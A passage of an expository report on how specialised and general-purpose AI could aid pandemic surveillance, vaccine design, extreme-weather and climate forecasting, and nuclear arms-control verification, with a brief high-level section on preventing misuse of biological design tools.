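Getting results faster also allows earlier detection. SecureBio said in August 2026 that it took 14 days to get from a sample to a usable result, and that it had a $17.2 million grant from the OpenAI Foundation to cut this to three days. If infections double every four days, they grow nearly sevenfold in the 11 days saved. To gain the same time by detecting a fainter signal, the network would need nearly seven times as much sequencing. Most of the improvement will come from faster transport, laboratory automation and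 better-organised computing, and will require little new research.

### After the alarm

In 2025 a contractor sequencing American sewage found fragments of the Covid virus's spike protein alongside apparently synthetic material, and reported that it could not rule out something malicious. The report, which reached public health leaders just before a holiday weekend, contained unlabelled diagrams and jargon and did not explain how the sample had been collected. Experts took several days to establish that the sequence was a contaminant from the laboratory.

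The story comes from *Why Metagenomic Surveillance Requires Investment in Decision-making Support, Not Just Technology* (2026), a paper from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security that proposes a framework called MetaBridge. The paper found no standard procedure for deciding whether such a signal is worrying or what to do about it. It recommends that governments agree in advance on several levels of concern, each specifying what actions to take, whom to notify, who has the authority to act and how quickly. Governments would still have to fill in the names and deadlines, which is probably the hardest part.

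The right response depends on where the signal appears. Anthrax in sewage from Uvalde, Texas, is unremarkable because the bacterium lives in the local environment. Nipah virus in Nashville is probably a laboratory error, so officials should first order a retest. Signs of engineering in an H5N1 genome need urgent expert attention. During the 2024 outbreak of H5N1 in American dairy cows, sewage tests detected the virus at several sites, and health departments launched costly investigations. The source turned out to be milk processing and water used to wash farm vehicles.

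*High-throughput sequencing reveals the virome characteristics of wastewater in Gansu Province, China* recommends a second sample and a different kind of test after any unexpected finding. This is sensible, but if infections double every four days, they will more than triple during a week's wait for another sample. Acting at once, however, risks responding to a false alarm. False alarms from BioWatch, the American government's network of air samplers meant to detect biological attacks, made state and local officials trust it less.

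A case from the 2026 World Cup went better. Matus and Harrison (2026), in *A National Viral Radar for a Global Mass Gathering*, describe how their company, Biobot, monitored sewage from about 14 million people with probes for more than 3,000 viruses. Rubella appeared at only one site. The amount stayed flat, unlike in a spreading infection, and the sequence matched a vaccine or laboratory strain. A quick online search then found a nearby facility that makes rubella products, a possible source. Biobot could not confirm this explanation with PCR because nobody had validated a rubella test for sewage.

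### What a general-purpose model can add

The rubella investigation involved comparing sequences, checking a trend and searching the web for a nearby laboratory. General-purpose models can already do all of this. SecureBio gives them flagged reads, notes on what each part matches, access to a standard sequence-search tool and written criteria for judging the results. The models handle the clear-cut cases, which has cut the work for human reviewers by about 80 percent. SecureBio's update does not report how often the models wrongly dismiss a read, which is the most important error. Measuring it would take more tests with deliberately added viruses.

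Frontier language models would be better used on the few reads that conventional software cannot explain than on every read. A 2025 essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, imagined them analysing billions of reads a day, but this would be expensive. SecureBio plans to sequence 80 billion read pairs a week. Each pair comes to roughly 100 tokens, the chunks of text that language models process, so reading everything would take about 8 trillion tokens. Even at 10 cents per million tokens, this would cost $800,000 a week, for a job that conventional software does well.

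They could also help officials. In the 2025 false alarm, a model could have compared the synthetic material with common laboratory sequences and rewritten the report in plain language. It could have listed questions for the officials to ask the contractor, though it could not have supplied the missing details about the sample.

The hardest case is a sequence that resembles nothing known. A superintelligence might be able to work out from the genome alone whether such a virus infects humans and how easily it spreads, which could save weeks. But a sewage sample does not show how many people are ill, or whether the virus came from people at all. Answering those questions takes new observations, as it did with the asteroid 2024 YR4. A general-purpose model could draft a PCR test for the new sequence within minutes, but a laboratory would still have to validate it before health workers could use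 it to find infected people.

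## Designing vaccines and other medical countermeasures

Once a laboratory has the genome of a new virus, scientists can start designing a vaccine or a treatment, and specialised software already does much of this work. In 2020 scientists designed one successful Covid vaccine in two days, but regulators did not authorise it until eleven months later. Better design software would therefore save little time unless AI can also speed up testing, manufacturing and approval.

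### How software designs an antigen

A vaccine exposes the immune system to a harmless piece of a pathogen, called an antigen, so that the body can make antibodies before a real infection. Most Covid vaccines use the spike protein, which attaches the virus to human cells. The part of the spike that touches the cell, called the receptor-binding domain, is a chain of about 200 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. Amino acids come in 20 kinds. A chain of that length therefore has 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, possible sequences, so designers need software to pick out a few worth making.

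Vaccine designers usually start with the shape of the target protein, because antibodies recognise shapes. AlphaFold, a specialised system from Google DeepMind, predicts how a chain of amino acids will fold. It compares the chain with related natural ones, because positions that tend to change together often touch in the folded protein. AlphaFold-Multimer does the same for several proteins at once, so it can predict whether an antibody will fit its target.

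Protein language models use sequences alone. Researchers at Meta trained one called ESM by hiding amino acids in millions of natural proteins and having the model predict the missing ones. Designers can then score a mutation by comparing two of its predicted probabilities:

score = log [P(new amino acid) / P(original amino acid)]

A positive score means that the new amino acid looks more natural in that position than the original, not that the immune system will respond to it.

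Designers can generate candidates by mutating a natural protein, calculating a sequence that represents a whole family of viruses, or having a generative model propose a protein from scratch. Programs such as Rosetta and FoldX then estimate the energy of each folded candidate. Lower energy generally means a more stable protein. Designers rank the candidates by their combined scores and send the best to a laboratory.

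Laboratory work is essential because no program reliably predicts how a living immune system will react. In an interview with the vaccine alliance Gavi, *Could AI help us develop vaccines against viruses that don’t yet exist?* (2026), the Cambridge vaccinologist Jonathan Heeney says AI "is not replacing immunologists or vaccinologists". He says his team might make synthetic genes for the top 10 to 20 antigens and test each one.

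### A computer-designed coronavirus vaccine

In June 2026 the *Journal of Infection* published the first human trial of pEVAC-PS. Heeney's group designed the vaccine to protect against all sarbecoviruses, the group of coronaviruses that includes the viruses that cause SARS and Covid-19.

To design the antigen in *A computationally designed antigen eliciting broad humoral responses against SARS-CoV-2*, Vishwanath, Carnell and colleagues (2023) collected the known sarbecovirus spike sequences, built a family tree from the receptor-binding domains and calculated a core sequence close to every virus on the tree. They then examined the sites where three well-studied antibodies attach, two of which hardly differ between the viruses and one of which varies a great deal. In the winning design, they matched one of the stable sites to the original SARS virus and covered the variable site with a sugar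 molecule, so that the immune response would focus on features the viruses share. They used FoldX to find a place for the sugar that would not destabilise the protein. They tested the designs in groups of six mice and chose the one that produced the best or second-best antibody binding to each of four viruses.

This antigen can fairly be called "computer-designed", but it is "AI-designed", as the University of Cambridge describes it, only in a loose sense. The university says that the team used machine learning, but the published methods don't mention a neural network. They consist of family-tree statistics, structural modelling and energy calculations. People decided which antibody sites to keep or hide, and they chose the final design based on tests in mice.

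The university also says that nobody had previously tested a vaccine in humans whose active component came entirely from computer simulations. The Institute for Protein Design's *First vaccine targeting SARS virus family enters human trials* (2026) calls SKYCovione, a Covid vaccine from 2022, the first computer-designed medicine. However, only the particle that carries SKYCovione's antigen was designed by computer, and the antigen itself comes from the virus. A better counterexample is the Imbokodo HIV vaccine trial, which tested "mosaic" antigens that an algorithm had assembled from many HIV strains. The trial enrolled about 2,600 women and ended in 2021 without showing significant protection, so an antigen designed to cover many strains can still fail.

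The pEVAC-PS trial was too small to show whether the vaccine protects anyone. Lutton (2026), in *Researchers test single vaccine built to prevent future coronavirus pandemics*, reports that the 39 participants were healthy adults already vaccinated against Covid. Four groups received two doses each, at 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 milligrams per dose, and no group started a higher dose until safety results were in from the group before. The vaccine consists of DNA, which a fine jet of liquid carries into the skin without a needle, and the body's own cells then use it to make the antigen.

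The volunteers tolerated all four doses, and none had a serious side effect. One person had seven severe reactions after the first dose, probably because of a Covid infection that week. Antibody levels rose modestly in the higher-dose groups. Some antibodies recognised parts of the spike that many sarbecoviruses share, as the designers intended.

Covid was spreading throughout the trial, so some of the antibodies may have come from infections rather than the vaccine. The registry entry, ISRCTN's *Phase I vaccine study of pEVAC-PS coronavirus vaccine*, lists no placebo group that could have separated the two effects. The trial initially excluded anyone with signs of a past infection, but in 2023 it began accepting people whose last infection was more than 180 days earlier.

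The animal results do not fully support Heeney's claim that his team has made vaccine development "future proof". In guinea pigs, antibodies from a low dose of an mRNA version of the vaccine neutralised the first Omicron variant but not XBB.1.5, which spread later. Antibodies from a dose nearly five times as large neutralised both. Vishwanath and colleagues write that the antigen may need updates.

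### Preparing for whole families of viruses

Heeney told Clinical Research News that each vaccine would cover one virus family or group of pathogens, rather than every disease (*DIOSynVax Advances Broadly Protective Vaccine Platform with Phase 1 Proof of Concept*, 2026). His group's next results, in November 2026, were for an mRNA vaccine against H5 bird flu. EARA's *AI-designed vaccine protects mice and ferrets from bird flu* (2026) reports that all the mice given this vaccine survived infection with each of three strains, compared with 100, 67 and 50 percent of those given a conventional vaccine.

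Five of six ferrets given the new vaccine survived, compared with three of six given the conventional one. If the vaccines were equally good, a gap at least that large in the new one's favour would occur by chance about 27 percent of the time. Kenworthy (2026), in *Darwin Fellow harnesses AI to create vaccine effective against future strains*, describes the result as complete protection in animals, but only the mice were completely protected.

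Researchers can also find broadly protective antigens without AI. *A vaccine central in A(H5) influenza antigenic space confers broad immunity* describes a map of bird flu strains, arranged by how antibodies respond to them. The researchers designed antigens that belong near the middle of the map. In ferrets, one of these antigens gave as much protection against a different strain as a vaccine matched to that strain did.

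The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine research, also wants designs ready before an outbreak. The H5N1 bird flu now killing birds does not spread easily between people, so a pandemic would probably come from a strain that had adapted to humans. CEPI-backed scientists therefore use AI trained on structural and immunological data to predict important mutations and design stable antigens that allow for them. CEPI's Tim Endy says the antigens could "potentially" give very high protection, but only human trials can establish whether they do.

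CEPI's *Getting ahead of pandemic threats with better, faster, AI vaccine design* reports that antigen design has also become faster for another family, the arenaviruses. Scientists took three months to design an antigen for Lassa virus, then used what they had learned to design one for its relative Junín in three weeks. They now have designs for 15 arenaviruses and expect to design an antigen for a new member of the family in days or hours. Much of this speedup comes from knowledge of the family, so a virus from an unstudied family would probably take longer.

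### What general models added in the Virtual Lab

Language models can also decide which specialised tools to use. *The Virtual Lab* (Swanson, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a team of language-model agents that designed nanobodies to bind to JN.1 and KP.3, two recent variants of the Covid virus. Nanobodies are small antibody fragments that might serve as treatments. One agent acted as principal investigator and ran meetings, others took roles such as immunologist or computational biologist, and a critic looked for mistakes.

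Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, explain how the work was divided:

| Who or what | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Language-model agents | Chose to modify four known nanobodies, selected the tools, put together the design process and checked each other's reasoning and code |
| ESM | Estimated which mutations looked natural and stable |
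| AlphaFold-Multimer | Predicted how each mutated nanobody would fit the spike |
| Rosetta | Refined the structures and estimated how tightly they would bind |
| People | Set the problem, gave broad feedback and ran the laboratory tests |

The agents combined the three tools' results into a single score and selected 92 nanobodies. Bacteria produced more than 90 percent of them in soluble form, so most of the mutations had not ruined the protein. Two showed promising new binding, one to both JN.1 and KP.3 and the other to JN.1 alone. The researchers still had to find out whether either could stop an infection or was safe for patients.

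People wrote only about 1 percent of the text in the project, and the agents had a working design process within days. In Biohub's *With no need for sleep or food, AI-built 'scientists'*, John Pak, whose laboratory tested the nanobodies, described the agents' approach as creative but reasonable. The language models did much of the work of choosing and connecting the tools, which specialists would otherwise have done, but specialised software still made the predictions about proteins. The project is good evidence that general-purpose models are useful, but it involved no superintelligence, and people set the goal.

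Developers have since extended the idea. *Protein Design with Agent Rosetta* (2026) presents an agent built specifically to work with the Rosetta software. CEPI and its partners are planning a much larger project, the Pandemic Preparedness Engine. In *How AI is reshaping global preparedness for infectious disease*, Thomsen and Hatchett (2026) describe agents that would work with data from every stage of vaccine development, from the first genomes to the application for approval. Researchers could also use the Engine to judge whether a new virus might cause a pandemic, propose antigens and simulate manufacturing, according to Wahome in *Building a global AI platform for pandemic preparedness*. The World Economic Forum launched the project in January 2026 and was still inviting partners to help shape it.

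### Where the time goes

CEPI's 100 Days Mission aims to have a vaccine ready within 100 days of recognising that a new pathogen could cause a pandemic. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat's *100 Days Mission Implementation Report* (2026) applies the same goal to tests and treatments. Moderna's Covid vaccine, one of the fastest ever developed, took 342 days from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation in the United States.

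| Step | Dates in 2020 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the design | 11–13 January | 2 |
| Making and checking the first doses, and preparing the first trial | 13 January–16 March | 63 |
| Early human trials, up to the start of the large trial | 16 March–27 July | 133 |
| Large trial, up to its main result | 27 July–30 November | 126 |
| Regulatory review | 30 November–18 December | 18 |

Design took less than 1 percent of the time, partly because earlier research on the related MERS virus had shown how two amino-acid changes could hold a spike protein in the right shape. Moderna made doses during the trials, so manufacturing does not appear as a separate delay. Even so, the company expected to deliver only about 20 million doses in the United States by the end of the year, enough for 10 million people.

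A deadline of 100 days would have passed on 20 April, five weeks into the first human trial. The large trial alone took longer than 100 days. Its 30,000 volunteers received two doses of vaccine or placebo 28 days apart. The main analysis counted only infections from 14 days after the second dose, so no case could count until a volunteer had been in the trial for six weeks. The researchers then had to wait for enough people to fall ill. Of the 196 cases in the main result, 185 were in the placebo group and 11 in the vaccine group, so the vaccine prevented about 94 percent of cases.

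General-purpose models could shorten some of the work around the trials. CEPI's *AI projects* lists planning trials, predicting side effects, preparing regulatory applications and improving manufacturing. An agent can draft a trial protocol or check an application overnight. This might save weeks in total, but the immune system would still need time to respond to each dose.

A superintelligence might simulate the human body well enough to make the large trial unnecessary. In 2020 this could have saved up to 126 days, far more than faster design would have. But regulators would first need to see its predictions hold up in many real trials, preferably before the emergency. A trial also checks for harm, though it can miss rare reactions. If none of 15,000 vaccinated people has a particular reaction, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 5,000, which would mean 200,000 cases among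 a billion people.

People can save much of the same time without superintelligence. Regulators approve flu vaccines for each year's new strains without a new trial that waits for infections, because they already know that type of vaccine well. They could do the same for other virus families if researchers tested prototype vaccines in advance. Scientists can also find out within weeks whether a vaccine works by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, although this may be too dangerous when the disease has no good treatment. CEPI plans to install adaptable production technology at regional manufacturers and give regulators data on it before an outbreak.

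But preparation in normal times is slow. Vishwanath and colleagues designed the pEVAC-PS antigen in June 2020. Its trial opened to volunteers 18 months later and took about 20 months to recruit 39 people. The results came out nearly three years after that. *The challenge of patient recruitment into early phase clinical trials* describes a Covid vaccine trial for people with immune deficiencies that enrolled about eight patients a month. Trials of the major Covid vaccines enrolled between 30 and about 12,400 healthy volunteers a month.

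Money is another obstacle. In 2027, Heeney's group could start making a flu vaccine meant to last several seasons, if it finds the funding. According to the news site Devex, CEPI needs $3.6 billion for its new strategy and has secured $1.1 billion.

Even a vaccine ready in 100 days could come too late. Suppose 100 people have a virus at the start of that period and infections double every four days. After 100 days, 25 doublings would bring the number above three billion. Real epidemics slow down as people avoid one another and become immune, but vaccines would still need to be combined with early detection, protective equipment and isolation. Broad vaccines given or stockpiled in advance could provide some protection from the first day if the virus belongs to a family they cover.

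### Misuse of biological design tools

Tools that help scientists design protective proteins may also help attackers make a pathogen more dangerous. Faster design could even favour the attacker, who does not have to prove that a product is safe or make billions of doses. Kim and colleagues welcome the Virtual Lab's AI agents because they could open advanced protein design to institutions with fewer experts, but wider access would also lower the barrier for a malicious group. Such a group would still need materials, laboratory skill and tests, since most computer designs fail.

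The usual reply is managed access, in which an organisation keeps a powerful tool on its own computers and decides who may use it and for what. Wahome says the Pandemic Preparedness Engine will vet researchers and training data, run on secure computers, control data transfers and use an AI "biosecurity agent" to watch for misuse as it happens. Managed access could let defenders use new tools without giving attackers the same help, but that depends on how often the vetting and monitoring fail, which nobody can know before the system is in use.

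Managed access also cannot restrict tools that are already public. Anyone can download versions of AlphaFold and ESM, and their developers cannot recall the copies. Strict controls can also hinder defenders, since an outbreak may begin in a country whose scientists have no access. CEPI hopes to avoid this with a network of regional computing centres.

A specialised service is easier to control than a general agent. If a service accepts only viral proteins and returns only vaccine antigens, its operators can check every request against that narrow purpose. A general agent that can search the literature, plan experiments and write its own software can be used for many more tasks, so its operators must anticipate far more kinds of misuse.

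## Forecasting extreme weather and climate catastrophe

Forecasters can't experiment on the whole atmosphere the way vaccine designers can test a program's suggestions in a laboratory. They test their software on past weather, which may contain nothing like the worst disasters to come. Storms and heatwaves are not existential hazards, but forecasts of them provide some of the best evidence on how specialised AI behaves out of distribution, meaning in conditions unlike its training data. Failures in such conditions would matter much more in forecasts of extreme climate change, which Ord considers about as great an existential risk as nuclear war.

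### How a learned model steps the weather forward

A conventional weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid and solves equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture. A learned model replaces the equations with a neural network trained on past weather. The training data are usually ERA5, a reconstruction of the world's weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) made by combining old observations with a physical model.

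Alet, Andersson and colleagues (2026), in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, describe a recent example from Google DeepMind called WeatherNext Cyclones. It starts from two descriptions of the atmosphere, taken six hours apart. Each contains 84 quantities, such as temperature and wind at various heights, for about a million points around the globe. The network then predicts the next description:

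state in 6 hours = network(state now, state 6 hours ago, random noise)

The software feeds each prediction back in as the new starting point, and 60 steps make a 15-day forecast. The noise differs in each run, so repeated runs give a range of possible forecasts, called an ensemble.

Physical models also produce ensembles, but each run takes a lot of computing, so forecasters usually run only about 50. Once trained, a learned model can run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster, and WeatherNext Cyclones can produce 1,000 forecasts in minutes. Larger ensembles matter most for unlikely disasters. If a city has a 1 in 500 chance of a direct hit, an ensemble of 50 has only about a 10 percent chance of including at least one forecast that shows it, while an ensemble of 1,000 has an 86 percent chance.

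Learned weather models are fast, but most still take their starting state from a physical forecasting system. The atmosphere is also chaotic, so small errors in that state grow until the forecast is useless, usually within a couple of weeks, and this would also be true of a superintelligence's forecasts.

A weather model predicts what will happen on particular days, while a climate emulator estimates how the climate will respond to changes such as rising greenhouse gases. Some emulators step forward in time as weather models do, and others convert a timeline of emissions directly into a timeline of temperatures. *How Can Machine Learning Emulators Best Support Climate Science?* (2026) explains that emulators can be trained on observations or on the output of physical climate models. Only model output is available for a much hotter world.

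Climate emulators are again attractive for their speed. *Stratospheric Aerosol Injection as a Deep Reinforcement Learning Problem* (2019) reports that HadCM3, an older and relatively fast climate model, took about 15 hours to simulate one year on one processor thread. At that rate, a thousand simulated years would take 625 days. An emulator that needs milliseconds per step lets researchers compare thousands of policies.

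### Removing the strongest storms from training

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, ran a direct test of whether a learned model can forecast something stronger than it has seen. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but absent from the record. They took FourCastNet, an early AI weather model, and trained it on five versions of the ERA5 data:

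- the full data from 1979 to 2015;
- the data without tropical cyclones of roughly Category 3 to 5, which removed a quarter of the samples;
- the data without a random quarter of the samples, but with all the strong cyclones left in;
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific;
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

They trained five copies on each version and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. In these data, a Category 5 cyclone's central air pressure falls below 970 hectopascals, and lower pressure means a stronger storm.

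The copies whose training data included strong cyclones forecast the intensification fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. Those trained without strong cyclones from any region predicted pressures that barely fell below 980 hPa. When the team started them from a storm that was already very strong, they forecast that it would weaken. Removing data at random had not caused these errors, so they came from the missing storms rather than the smaller amount of data.

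This failure is dangerous because the usual checks do not reveal it. The copies trained without strong cyclones forecast everyday weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones about as well as the other copies. A forecaster would have seen a prediction of a moderate storm, with no sign that it was wrong.

The training data still contained storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these did not help because they draw their energy from a different process. Strong tropical cyclones in another ocean did help, since the copies trained without strong western Pacific cyclones still matched the fully trained ones on 3 of the 13 western Pacific test storms and had some skill on the rest.

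The same effect probably explains why two AI models, GraphCast and AIFS, successfully forecast the rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 60 millimetres fell around the city in 12 hours, while the highest figure in the training data for that area was 33. Both models predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third model, FuXi, got the timing right but predicted less than 33 millimetres.

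Similar storms had brought as much rain to other parts of the Northern Hemisphere, and the team's analysis suggests that GraphCast and AIFS had learned from those. The team calls this translocation, and found no evidence that the models extrapolated from weaker storms. The evidence is less direct than in the cyclone experiment, because retraining these larger models from scratch without the similar storms would have cost too much.

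### Records, averages and ensembles

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, studied many more events. They collected all of the roughly 249,000 cases in 2020 in which the temperature or wind at a point on land broke that place's record for the month. One heatwave can account for many of these cases, since it breaks records at neighbouring points. The AI models GraphCast, FuXi and Pangu-Weather mostly beat ECMWF's high-resolution physical model on ordinary days, but the physical model was better on the record-breaking cases at almost every forecast length. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their forecasts had a soft upper limit.

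Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that this comparison was unfair. The three AI models give a single forecast and are trained to minimise squared error, which pushes their forecasts towards the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose 36°C and 42°C are equally likely and the record is 40°C. The forecast with the smallest expected squared error is 39°C, so the model predicts no record despite a 50 percent chance of one. A single run of a physical model gives one of the two outcomes, and will look better if researchers score only the days when a record fell.

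Zhang and colleagues knew of the selection problem and got similar results when they selected cases based on the forecasts instead. They also expected AI ensembles to have the same trouble with record-breaking weather, because the ensembles are trained on the same historical data. Wessel and colleagues tested this by comparing two AI ensembles from Google DeepMind, WeatherNext 2 and the operational version of GenCast, with ECMWF's physical ensemble on record heat in 2022.

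The AI ensembles gave better probabilities for record heat three days ahead, with Brier scores (the average squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome) 24 and 21 percent lower than the physical ensemble's. Between 39 and 45 percent of the records were hotter than every run in the physical ensemble, compared with 9 to 21 percent for the AI ensembles. A simple statistical correction reduced the physical ensemble's figure to between 9 and 16 percent, but its probabilities for records were still worse than the AI ensembles'. Much of the gap in missed records therefore came from a bias that weather services already know how to correct.

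The result also depends on which data are treated as the true temperature. ERA5 shows about 623,000 heat records in 2022 and ECMWF's operational data show about 796,000, but only 317,000 appear in both. The AI ensembles clearly led when judged against the operational data, which were used in the final stage of their training, but had mixed results against ERA5. Judged against readings from 5,778 weather stations, they led by 7 to 19 percent. The study covers only temperature in one year, so the physical models may still have their advantage on record wind and cold.

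### Where cyclones go and how strong they become

The evidence on tropical cyclones is also more favourable to newer models. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested the AI ensembles GenCast, WeatherNext 2 (under its technical name, FGN) and Nvidia's FourCastNet 3 on 178 cyclones. It measured how much probability each ensemble gave to the places where the storm went, using only storms that every ensemble had picked up often enough to compare.

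| AI ensemble | Storms compared | Share of storms located better than by the physical ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet 3 | 106, from 2021–2023 | 58% |
| GenCast | 106, from 2021–2023 | 68% |
| GenCast, operational version | 41, from 2025 | 78% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 41, from 2025 | about 90% |

On a general score for wind and pressure, the two operational learned models improved on the physical ensemble more around cyclones than worldwide. If learned models were good only at ordinary weather, we would expect the reverse. But they still underestimated peak winds, and the physical ensemble's forecasts of those winds were closer.

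The studies' findings conflict less than their titles suggest. Averaging can explain some of the poor results on records, but not the experiment with the missing cyclones, because all the copies of FourCastNet used the same training method and only some failed. The models that did well in 2025 had many strong cyclones in their training data. Many local heat records probably resemble hot weather that has occurred somewhere else, and a cyclone's path depends mainly on common large-scale winds. AI can do worse when the path itself is unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) found that Pangu-Weather beat physical models on cyclone tracks overall but not on sudden turns.

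Specialised AI therefore forecasts many extremes well if they have a precedent somewhere in the world, but nobody has shown that it is reliable for those without one. Physical models can do better on unprecedented extremes because their equations still apply. These models have no intelligence, so specialised AI's failures on such extremes do not by themselves show that unforeseen hazards require general intelligence.

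Models trained on ERA5 underestimate peak winds partly because the dataset is too coarse to show a cyclone's strongest winds. Alet and colleagues added records of nearly 5,000 real cyclones to the training data for WeatherNext Cyclones. Its wind speed error three days ahead was almost 4 knots smaller than that of a specialised American physical model. Its average position error five days ahead was 230 kilometres, compared with 370 for ECMWF's ensemble.

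Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center began using WeatherNext Cyclones in 2025. They normally average several models, and Alet and colleagues found that adding their model to the average reduced position errors by 28 percent and wind speed errors by 6 percent. For wind speed at longer range, the existing average was more accurate than WeatherNext Cyclones alone, so the physical models are still useful.

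### Emulating a climate nobody has seen

An emulator used to forecast catastrophic warming has to work in conditions far outside the historical record. Researchers can train it on simulations from physical climate models, but each simulation takes a lot of computing power, and the standard ones are too similar. In most of them, the main greenhouse gases rise and fall together, so an emulator can learn their combined effect without learning each gas's separate effect.

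This matters for proposals to cool the Earth by spraying sulphur into the upper atmosphere, where it forms particles that reflect sunlight. Womack, Bouabid and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal scenario design for climate emulation*, trained an emulator on six standard scenarios and tested it on one where sulphur limits the warming from high emissions. The emulator predicted temperature well until the spraying began, then predicted too little warming, so a government relying on it would have overestimated how well the spraying worked.

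To fix this, they design better training scenarios. They start with a trial timeline of emissions, run it through a simple climate model and train an emulator on the result. They then test the emulator on a range of target scenarios, calculate how each change to the timeline would affect its errors, adjust the timeline to reduce them and repeat. The resulting timelines are nothing like real policy. One swings between removing 46 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year and emitting 146 billion, but such swings show how quickly different parts of the climate respond.

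An emulator trained on one of these designed scenarios did better than one trained on the six standard ones. It reproduced the sulphur scenarios almost perfectly, but the team had included those among the targets. It also did well on most of the scenarios the team had held out. When they ran two designed timelines through a more detailed climate model, the resulting emulator's errors were on average about a third smaller on a set of policy scenarios it had not seen.

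Sudden shocks remain difficult to emulate. When carbon dioxide in the simple model quadrupled overnight, the designed scenarios made the emulator between 15 percent less accurate and 30 percent more accurate. The team has not yet tried the method on a full-scale climate model, and it tested sulphur with a model that treats the particles as short-lived pollution near the ground. An emulator also inherits the gaps in whatever it learns from, so if the physical model leaves out the collapse of an ice sheet, the emulator will too.

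More training data on sulphur spraying are becoming available. *Spatiotemporal Pyramid Flow Matching for Climate Emulation* (2025) presents 33,739 simulated years from ten climate models, the first collection of its kind to include spraying. The researchers set aside one model's spraying experiment to test whether an emulator could reproduce a climate model's response to spraying when that response was not in its training data.

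Little similar work seems to exist on nuclear or volcanic winter, in which soot from burning cities or sulphur from a huge eruption would block sunlight for years. *GCMagicc v1* (2026) compares several learned emulators, and even the one with the most complete inputs has no separate input for volcanoes. The historical record would not be enough to train an emulator for such winters, because the largest eruption since 1979, Pinatubo in 1991, cooled the world by only about half a degree.

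Scientists can simulate such winters with physical models and could train an emulator on the results. The emulator would let them test many amounts of soot and many seasons, which would help in planning food supplies. But one of the largest uncertainties is how much soot the fires would send into the upper atmosphere, and a faster climate model cannot settle that.

### Supplying the missing extremes

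Weather services are already combining AI and physical models. The most common method runs a physical model while continually nudging its large-scale winds and temperatures towards an AI forecast. The physical equations fill in the local detail. *WP-MIP* (McTaggart-Cowan, Magnusson and colleagues, 2026), an international comparison of weather models, reports that AI forecasts are accurate over ten days but unrealistically smooth, and that these hybrids gain from both approaches. A hybrid could still go wrong if the AI forecast missed the large-scale pattern.

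Researchers can also use weather models to create extreme events. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used a model that can calculate how small changes in the starting conditions would alter the outcome, and repeatedly adjusted those conditions. The resulting storm turned west towards the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, and its central pressure was more than 20 hectopascals lower than Sandy's. They produced similar storms from four other hurricanes. Developers could add such cases to the training data, but they would first have to check that the storms are physically realistic.

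Rare-event sampling gets extremes from a physical model without waiting centuries for them to occur by chance. Researchers run many copies of the model, stop those that are not heading towards an extreme and make slightly altered copies of those that are. They keep track of the copying so they can still calculate how rare each event is. The method depends on guessing early which runs will lead to an extreme, and a fast AI model can make that guess. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) applies this approach to a climate model. In their cyclone study, Sun and colleagues suggested adding the extremes found this way to the AI model's training data.

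None of these remedies needs agency, because people choose which hazard to study and the software carries out a fixed procedure. A general-purpose coding agent could help write that software, but the forecasts would still come from specialised and physical models.

### Emissions and the right to cool the planet

Better storm forecasts save lives when people can evacuate, but nobody can evacuate from global warming, and decades of reasonably good climate projections have not stopped it. Yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 60 percent higher than in 1990, when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report. A superintelligence might help more by inventing cheaper clean energy than by improving the projections, but people would still have to build the new power plants and close the old ones.

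Sulphur spraying raises a harder political problem, because one large country could probably afford to do it alone. It would change rainfall as well as temperature, so some countries might lose while others gained. If it stopped suddenly after many years, the warming it had suppressed would return quickly. In February 2024, governments at the United Nations Environment Assembly failed to agree to set up an expert group to study such techniques. An accurate emulator could predict what a given amount of spraying would do to each country's harvests. That might help governments negotiate, or it might make agreement harder because the losing countries could see how large their losses would be.

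## Verifying nuclear arms control

Governments have far more experience negotiating over nuclear weapons than over sulphur spraying, and have been arguing since 1946 about how to check arms limits. Arms control can keep arsenals smaller, though it cannot rule out nuclear war. A government that knows what the other side has is also less likely to build more weapons just in case.

Verification means checking that the parties are keeping to an agreement, and the method depends on what the agreement limits.

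| What the verifier must establish | Main sensors | Job for AI | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and location of missiles, submarines and bombers | Optical and radar satellites | Counting objects and flagging changes | Mobile launchers away from base |
| Number of warheads on each missile | Inspectors, or very sharp satellite images | Little so far | Whether an object is a warhead or a decoy |
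| That nobody has tested a weapon | Seismometers, underwater microphones, low-frequency sound detectors, air samplers | Linking signals and classifying their source | Very small explosions |
| That nobody has diverted uranium or plutonium | Scales, radiation detectors, seals, cameras | Reviewing camera images | Losses smaller than the measurement error |

### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It is not yet in force because several of the 44 countries that must ratify it, including the United States and China, have not done so. The organisation responsible for the treaty, the CTBTO, nevertheless runs a worldwide network of monitoring stations.

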